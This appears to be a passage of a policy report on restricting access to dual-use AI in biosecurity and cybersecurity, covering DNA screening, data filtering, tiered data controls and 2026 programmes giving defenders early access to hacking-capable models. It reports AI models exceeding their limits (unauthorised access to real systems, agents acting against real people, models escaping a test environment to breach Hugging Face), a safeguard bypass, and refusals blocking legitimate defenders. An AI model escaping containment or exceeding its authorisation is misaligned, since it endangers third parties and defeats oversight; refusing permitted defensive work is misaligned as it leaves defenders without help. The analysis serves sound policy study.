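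The danger from the remaining 3 percent is hard to judge because the team never made any of the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out (WBHM, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*). Wittmann and other researchers have run such tests with harmless proteins. The results suggest that the design tools they examined may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated software.

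Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the four tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. But the researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, because it checks for resemblance to known threats. Software that predicts what a sequence would do might stay effective for longer, but no version is ready for use. In *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, Schneier (2025) expects AI's ability to design dangerous things to improve faster than its ability to detect them.

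The private report worked much better here than selective sharing did in the H5N1 dispute, mainly because the weakness was in software that a few suppliers could repair for the whole industry. Nobody had to develop a vaccine or persuade people to take it. There also seem to have been few attackers. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at Twist, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Keeping a flaw confidential for ten months is less risky under those conditions than it would be for a flaw in a web browser.

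### Who may see the details?

Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the software. Wittmann estimated that the decision took between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some of the experts the group consulted wanted it to publish everything so that other people could build defences, while some thought it should share nothing. The reviewers at Science asked for some of the details the group had withheld from the paper it submitted.

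The authors considered whether publishing each item of their material would make harm any easier, given that anyone can already download the design tools. This allowed them to include a lot of information in the final paper that they had left out of an earlier version, posted in December 2024. Alexanian said that people in the field found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it included data.

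The authors divided what remained into three tiers, in increasing order of concern:

- the variant sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught
- the code for repeating the whole study.

IBBIS controls access to all three. Under the procedure described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS can release material publicly once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. The project gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. As far as Horvitz knows, this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement.

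The rules are fairly generous to legitimate researchers. Alexanian said the committee expects to admit applicants unless it finds a reason to refuse them. Someone without a recognised institution can explain why, and anyone IBBIS refuses gets a list of reasons and can dispute them. But when dangerous applicants are rare, even a small error rate can mean refusing more honest researchers than attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply, one of them is dangerous, and the committee wrongly refuses 2 percent of the rest. It would turn away about 20 honest researchers to stop one attacker. That might still be worthwhile for the code, but it makes the right to dispute a refusal important.

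The DNA companies got what they needed within months, but an academic who wanted to use the full results to design a better screening method could not apply for them until late 2025. Wittmann hopes that other teams will move faster now that they have an example to follow. His own team has already used the scheme again, for the data from its 2026 study. This reuse is only modest evidence of success, because Alexanian co-authored both studies. The scheme will be easier to judge once more outsiders have used it.

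The restriction works only until someone recreates the material independently, and its designers don't claim otherwise. A skilled person could do this with public tools. The scheme mainly affects people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could use a finished file but could not produce one, and that group may shrink as AI makes the work easier to recreate. Diggans noted that the design tools in the study were already two years old when the paper came out, and suggested repeating the exercise every six months. The scheme has permanent funding, but it may end up guarding mostly obsolete files unless IBBIS regularly uses its power to release them.

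### Leaving data out of AI training

A developer can also restrict data by not training a model on it. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Its training data came from every domain of life, but the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, Evo 2 did poorly when tested on predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people. The paper reports a similar effect in ESM3, a model of proteins, which did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins.

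So omitting the data from training does reduce the targeted ability, but for everyone. Someone studying bacteria or human genes presumably loses little, but a vaccine researcher who wants to know which new variants might evade immunity loses the same help as an attacker. Sharing that help with defenders only would require a second model, trained on the missing data and available only to them.

The exclusion is also not a lasting barrier once a model is public, because users can find ways round it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, concluded this about the first Evo model. It also notes that only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguard of this kind.

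Filtering may work better for models that learn from ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of some of them. The filtered models scored much lower on questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They also resisted later training on the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after training. The paper found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

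This is a good result for open-weight models, whose makers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after releasing it. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. This weakness also means that filtering hinders honest users less, since a virologist can give the model the papers it hasn't seen. An attacker can do the same, but only if they know which papers to look for and can get them. The filter therefore protects best against people who would have relied on the model to tell them where to start.

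The protection from filtering training data also depends on what other developers do. If nine companies filter their data and a tenth releases an equally capable model without filtering, attackers can use that model. Each company's filtering still helps somewhat while unfiltered models are weaker or harder to run, but no company can make the protection last by itself.

A developer who wants to help defenders can instead train a model on the sensitive data and check who uses it, much as AI companies have done with some models that can hack. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes this for biology, with stricter access for riskier tools. Biohub, a research organisation that offers biological AI models online, already does a version of this. Its users must apply to work with certain keywords or sequences, and a review may take up to 30 days,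 according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. Most research can tolerate that wait, but in an outbreak where infections double every five days, they would multiply 64-fold in 30 days.

### Five levels of data

Evo 2's developers had to decide for themselves which training data to leave out. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) call for public rules on this that would apply before the data reach any developer. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on biological data in 2025, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists drew up early safety rules for genetic engineering.

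The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control on access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
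| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited users only |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

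At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer that holds the data. They would send it their code and take away only results that somebody had checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. This keeps q in the leakage threshold low, because users have no copies that could leak. But for the most hazardous data, researchers who trained a model inside the environment could not take the model out either, so they would depend on the environment for as long as they used the model.

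Bloomfield and colleagues say level 0 would include the vast majority of biological data, but they don't give a percentage. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) similarly describes the protected part as a narrow band. However, level 1 could cover genetic sequences from any virus that infects an animal or a plant, which would include a great deal of routine work on crop diseases and seasonal flu. The rules may therefore affect a large share of virus data even if they affect only a tiny share of all biological data, so the burden of level 1 matters more than the small size of levels 3 and 4 might suggest.

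The rules would apply only to new data. This limits disruption, since nobody would have to lock up databases that scientists use every day. Restricting those databases would achieve little anyway, because nobody can recall data that people have already copied. But the rules would also have less benefit, because developers could still train models on everything published before the rules began.

### Who would enforce the levels?

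Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write and regularly update the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board, or some of its members, would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body.

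Much of this design responds to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which both funds a large share of American biology and oversees its safety. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a funder, or a university policing its own staff, can be objective enough about these risks. They also note that NIH committees sometimes take months to decide who may see human genetic data, that some scientists find the decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. NIH's rules mostly bind institutions that take its money, so private companies can ignore them. The new rules would cover everyone. If Congress were slow to act, agencies such as NIH could introduce a first version.

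Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would do, because this wording leaves too much to local judgement, but their own proposal uses the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They acknowledge that the Board would have to turn these definitions into objective rules that name particular virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, a cautious university could put almost any virus data at level 3.

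The classification also assumes that genetic sequences alone reveal too little about traits such as transmissibility, an assumption Bloomfield and colleagues want others to test. They therefore give the highest levels to data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If AI can learn enough from the lower levels, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data. The Board would then have to choose between tightening level 1, which would greatly hinder ordinary virology, and accepting that the system protects less than intended.

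Legitimate researchers would in principle keep access, which the Evo 2 exclusion does not offer them, but in practice they could lose time, privacy and convenience. The suggested controls include logging users' stated intentions, monitoring how they type and, at level 4, facial recognition. Small laboratories could not afford their own secure environment, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Without that money, the rules would favour large institutions.

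An outbreak would be the hardest test of access controls, a problem raised in a University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak, which should cover cases like the publication of the Covid-19 genome in January 2020. However, somebody would have to declare the exemption within days, when the outbreak might still look small. The exemption would also come too late for research that needs to be done before an outbreak. Covid-19 vaccine designers relied on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses, and under these rules some new work of that kind would stay at level 3 until an outbreak began.

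Data levels are more likely than the IBBIS scheme to stay effective, because the information they restrict is harder to rediscover independently. Someone with a computer can repeat a study of protein-design software, but data on how viruses behave come from expensive laboratory work, so an attacker who can't get the data can't easily recreate them. Controlling the data would also make it more useful to exclude them from AI training, since they would be harder to find elsewhere. Developers might then feel able to release more of their models openly.

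This advantage depends on other countries. A laboratory abroad could measure the same properties of the same virus and post the results, and the American restriction would then burden American researchers without keeping the data from attackers. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect governments to see that the spread of these abilities is in nobody's interest. Governments had a similar reason to keep centrifuge research secret, and secrecy may have delayed the spread of that technology by some years but did not stop it.

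## What happened when AI companies gave hacking-capable models to defenders first?

An AI company that keeps a model on its own computers can cut off anyone who misuses it, which scientists cannot do with published data about a virus. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used this control over access to give selected defenders early use of models that are good at finding software flaws.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

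In early April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's skill at security to its broader ability to understand and modify complicated software. The developers of Evo 2 could leave dangerous viruses out of their training data, but hacking knowledge would be hard to exclude in the same way, because a model that can repair code has probably learned much of what it needs to break it.

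Anthropic instead limited who could use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

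Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explained the company's reasons for giving defenders a hacking-capable model first. Anthropic thought no AI company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. If someone released a similar model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. Anthropic also expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

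In the differential access framework, this is closest to denying access by default. The choice of partners suits that approach because so many other people use their software.

### More than ten thousand flaws

Within about a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and more than 10,000 between them. Several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Its security team judged the false alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

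The best comparison with an earlier model comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. This was not a controlled experiment, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But the flaws it had already fixed were no longer there to find, which makes the increase more impressive. The result suggests that early access let defenders find many flaws that they could not have found with the older model.

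The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found a large improvement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. AISI estimates that one of them, the 32-step "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos later completed this simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

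### Was finding or fixing the bottleneck?

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws. The table shows what happened to those it rated high or critical.

| Stage | Number by 22 May 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
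| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 reports include about 175 that people had not checked. Some maintainers had asked to receive the model's findings directly.)

Anthropic concludes that the limit on security used to be the speed of finding flaws, and is now the speed of checking, reporting and patching them. The table supports this, and shows that the longest queue was for checking. On that date, nobody had yet checked about 4,450 possible flaws the model had flagged. Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws, and maintainers had another 455 to patch. Most of the affected maintainers therefore didn't yet know that they had a problem.

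Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, so Anthropic and six outside security firms tried to reproduce each flaw and looked for existing fixes before reporting it. Several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Faster checking would therefore have moved part of Anthropic's queue to the volunteer maintainers.

The number of patches is low partly because many reports were only weeks old, well within the usual 90 days. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. It says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only the flaws already patched, it will rise as maintainers finish the harder ones. Users then have to install each patch, which can take months.

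Companies fixing their own code moved faster. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. These companies could assign paid staff to the work and did not need to persuade an outside volunteer that a flaw was real.

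Slow repair also makes leaks more dangerous. At the May snapshot, maintainers had fixed 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. In the earlier example with 20 units of effort on each side, that repair rate would lower the leakage threshold for a small release from 25 percent to about 3 percent. The final repair rate should be much higher, so the 3 percent threshold illustrates the risk only in the first months.

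Anthropic responded by shifting its support towards fixing flaws. It partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with reports. Many partners also began using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Preventing new flaws may matter most in the long run, because a flaw that never reaches users needs no disclosure or update.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a group from more than 15 countries, with more members from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

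The expansion partly answered the complaint that Glasswing had neglected the defenders who most needed help, but a supplier to hospitals is much more likely to qualify than a small hospital with one technician. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Two hundred partners was a small start, even if many of the others used the partners' software.

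### Who counts as a defender?

OpenAI had introduced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. About a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

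Anyone could apply for the basic level by verifying their identity. Approved users got existing models that were less likely to refuse legitimate security work. Users willing to undergo further checks could request a higher level, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might limit access where it could not see how people were using the model, for example when they reached it through another company's platform.

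OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about who should choose the defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted clear criteria and increasingly automatic checks, so that a small organisation could qualify even if it wasn't important to anyone else.

This is clearly attractive to trailing-edge organisations, which a programme based on importance tends to leave out. But an identity check reveals little about what someone intends to do. It can deter people who fear prosecution and makes it easier to ban a known offender, but it does less to stop a criminal who borrows an identity or steals an honest technician's account. OpenAI therefore also monitored use and gave its most permissive model to fewer people.

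The two companies' programmes overlapped. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among its participants, all of which were also Glasswing partners. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits, initially to four security companies, and gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British and American government testing bodies. Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program that let security professionals use its public models without some of the usual restrictions.

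Google joined them on 2 September with the Fairwind Program, after a smaller pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July. More than 650 partners could use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws, then writes and tests repairs. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology many others depend on. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) called the resulting head start an "adaptation window", much like Ee and Kraprayoon's adaptation buffer.

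| Programme | Reach | How the company chooses users | Main restricted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Importance of their software, and security requirements | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Expansion to thousands of people and hundreds of teams | Identity checks, with more checks for higher levels | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
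| Fairwind | More than 650 partners | Priority sectors, and background checks on organisations | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |

The rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* are mostly meant to prevent leakage. Partners may give access only to their own security staff, must track what those staff do, and cannot share or resell the model. Google's product also repairs flaws. Two of the company's managers, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), said they had prioritised fixing flaws over exploiting them when developing the model. This seems a sensible lesson from the spring, though an attacker could still use a list of unfixed flaws.

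Small organisations got help another way, through cybersecurity clinics. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics, which have given free practical support to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. Clinics are slower to expand than model access, but they supply the staff that these organisations lack.

### How long did the head start last?

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within weeks. On AISI's expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent on average, compared with 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete "The Last Ones", in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by mid-June.

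OpenAI was more confident than Anthropic about releasing hacking-capable models. In April it said that its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough to release its current models broadly, and that similar safeguards should be enough for stronger future models. Anthropic said in May that nobody had good enough safeguards, and repeated on 2 June that it had not yet developed them.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was also new, but came with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

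The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. When one of them blocked a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company admitted this would affect some legitimate scientific and security work.

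The original partners thus had about two months before the public could use a model of this class. The organisations that Anthropic announced on 2 June had a week, less the time they spent meeting the security requirements. Trusted defenders kept some advantage after the public release because they could still get a version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic later relaxed this restriction with Fable 5.1, launched around the same time as Fairwind. It let ordinary customers use the model to search for software flaws, but expected to keep sending requests for simulated break-ins and attack code to other models. Many more defenders could then look for weaknesses in their own code. Attackers also need to find flaws, so the policy can help them too, but it withholds help with the later steps.

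Access lists also don't control how a model behaves when authorised people use it. The Hacker News describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that the test environment was a simulation, and seem to have disregarded evidence that it was connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside security testing of unreleased models and strengthened its containment. AISI also disclosed an incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The usual leakage calculation assumes that the danger comes from an untrustworthy user, but in these incidents it came from the models' own behaviour.

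### The order on foreign nationals

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

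The letter cited national security but gave no details. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It found in tests that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could also produce the demonstration. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers already had this ability, so the bypass gave them almost nothing.

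That answers the particular finding well, though perhaps not every worry behind the order. A small failure can be a sign that larger ones are possible, and Anthropic accepted that somebody would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. But no tester had found one by then, and the government published no evidence of one.

Nationality was also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. Many criminals are American, and Glasswing, which had just added partners in more than 15 countries, depended for its protection on organisations abroad repairing software that Americans also use. Because Anthropic had to switch off both models completely, the order also stopped trusted American defenders from using Mythos 5.

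On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

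When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had met the Commerce Department's concerns, especially about foreign nationals, and this remains unclear. OpenAI had just limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, so the episode was not just a dispute with one company.

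Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for such failures. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first two criteria. A shared scale would not have stopped the government from acting, but it would have given both sides specific criteria to debate.

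### Open-weight models and distillation

The length of the head start also depends on how soon attackers can download a comparable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's measurements of this delay in mid-2026. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. It did about as well on individual security tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

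Open-weight models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered the testers, who tried again a few times when V4-Pro refused a task.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have reached its level between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against extrapolating this way, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open developers might take longer to match. In July, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, another strong open-weight model, still trailed the leading US closed models. Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

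Rivals can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can do this without stealing the stronger model if they collect enough of its answers. Limiting access to 50 organisations makes this difficult. A public release makes it easier, though classifiers that block the most dangerous answers also keep them out of a rival's training data. AISI measured only the size of the gap, so its results do not show how much distillation contributed.

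Distillation can shorten defenders' head start because someone with a stolen account can train another model on the first one's outputs, and that model keeps what it learned after the company closes the account. Rules against reselling access, like Google's, therefore help protect that head start as well as the company's income.

### Attacks in the autumn

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using free tools that automate a whole intrusion and were originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they combined these tools with cheap open models or with closed-model access bought from illegal resellers. One such attack reportedly compromised the European Commission.

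The rise in AI-driven attacks does not necessarily mean that the head start failed, because most of the weaknesses involved were not the software flaws that Glasswing set out to repair. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's explanation that attackers were looking for weak passwords, forgotten keys and systems accidentally left open to the internet, rather than using new software bugs or old ones that people had failed to patch.

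The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools gave a typical attacker no new kind of ability, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though that may change once someone designs a quieter one.

This is reason for optimism about the available defences, but much less so about whether people will use them. A neglected password was a smaller risk when a human attacker had to spend an afternoon looking for it. David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences were not yet reliable enough.

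The size of the increase is unclear. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the agency's totals for the year to August 2026: 1,831 reports of attacks, 337 that needed its support and 80 that were nationally significant. That year ended just before the rise began, so the totals are only a baseline. The agency may also be more likely to notice attacks by noisy tools than careful attacks by people.

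The rise in exploited flaws that Google counted in 2026 is more directly related to Glasswing's purpose, but it is still ambiguous evidence because attackers can learn from patches. Some of the extra attacks may have been a side effect of patches that protected everyone who installed them.

### A hardened network

On 1 December AISI published the results of its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike "The Last Ones", it had strong security controls and no route that its designers had deliberately left open. The work took five months.

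Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardened cyber range without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models did original security research and built their own tools during the runs, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

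AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it, and one important Windows defence was turned off for technical reasons. An error in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real networks differ in other ways, such as by relying heavily on cloud services.

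Some of the test's limitations may make it understate the threat. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks that larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. The NCSC said that many real companies are probably less secure than Zero Energy. But it also said that the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team.

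The pace of improvement is worrying for anyone planning a head start. In April, Mythos Preview attracted attention by defeating a small and weakly defended network. Eight months later, other models could defeat a hardened one. Defenders who spent the summer repairing the flaws Mythos Preview had found were preparing for a model that was already out of date, although stronger models can't use the flaws they repaired.

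The test also suggests that if capable models can find routes that expert designers did not know about, removing known flaws will not be enough, and organisations will need to notice intruders and contain them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports NCSC advice that organisations can follow without access to a restricted model: watching systems continuously, being able to isolate those that attackers reach, dealing with flaws "within hours, not days", and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them.

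### The missing comparison

Attacks rose after three companies had given defenders early access, but nobody can observe how many there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The rise might have come in May and been much worse, or thousands of other organisations might have repaired their systems over the summer.

The results partly support both stories. Open-source maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that one careful company reported. This favours restriction, because thousands more finders might mostly have added to the maintainers' work while attackers used the same flaws. But companies repaired their own code quickly when they had good tools, and many companies outside Glasswing could presumably have done the same. How much they lost by waiting depends on how many would have used the model, which nobody measured.

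GPT-5.5 is a partial comparison because it had abilities similar to Mythos Preview's and became public within a few months of that model's announcement. No obvious disaster followed, and the attacks that the NCSC described relied largely on open models and resold access. This is some evidence that releasing such a model with safeguards was tolerable, but it is very little evidence about releasing one without them, which was the danger that Anthropic had described.

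Researchers might get better evidence by comparing break-ins among organisations that joined Glasswing in April with break-ins among those that joined in June. However, Anthropic did not choose the organisations at random, and its first partners' repairs also protected the others, so the comparison might not clearly show even a real benefit. A more direct method would be to count the flaws that Mythos Preview found and that attackers later discovered before a patch was available. If there were many, the early reports probably prevented a lot of harm. Anthropic has said that it will publish much more detail about the flaws once the patches are in wide use.

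## What does restricting access cost defenders and open inquiry?

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts downloadable AI models and datasets. The company's security team wanted to use AI models to help analyse a record of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The requests had to include real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish them from an attacker's requests for help.

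The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), and they refused a large part of the work. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. This let the team do in hours what would usually take days.

The intruder turned out to be a group of models that had escaped from a test environment, where OpenAI was testing them with loosened safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face was already containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies made contact. The incident is therefore good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders, but weak evidence about where criminals get their tools.

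Hugging Face coped because it had the hardware and expertise to run a large model itself. A hospital in the same position might have had to wait for a consultant. Even so, the company said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Telling users apart

The same problem had annoyed security professionals for months. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into Anthropic's new safeguards in April. A better filter would prevent some of these refusals, but if an attacker and a defender send the same text, no filter based only on the text can distinguish them.

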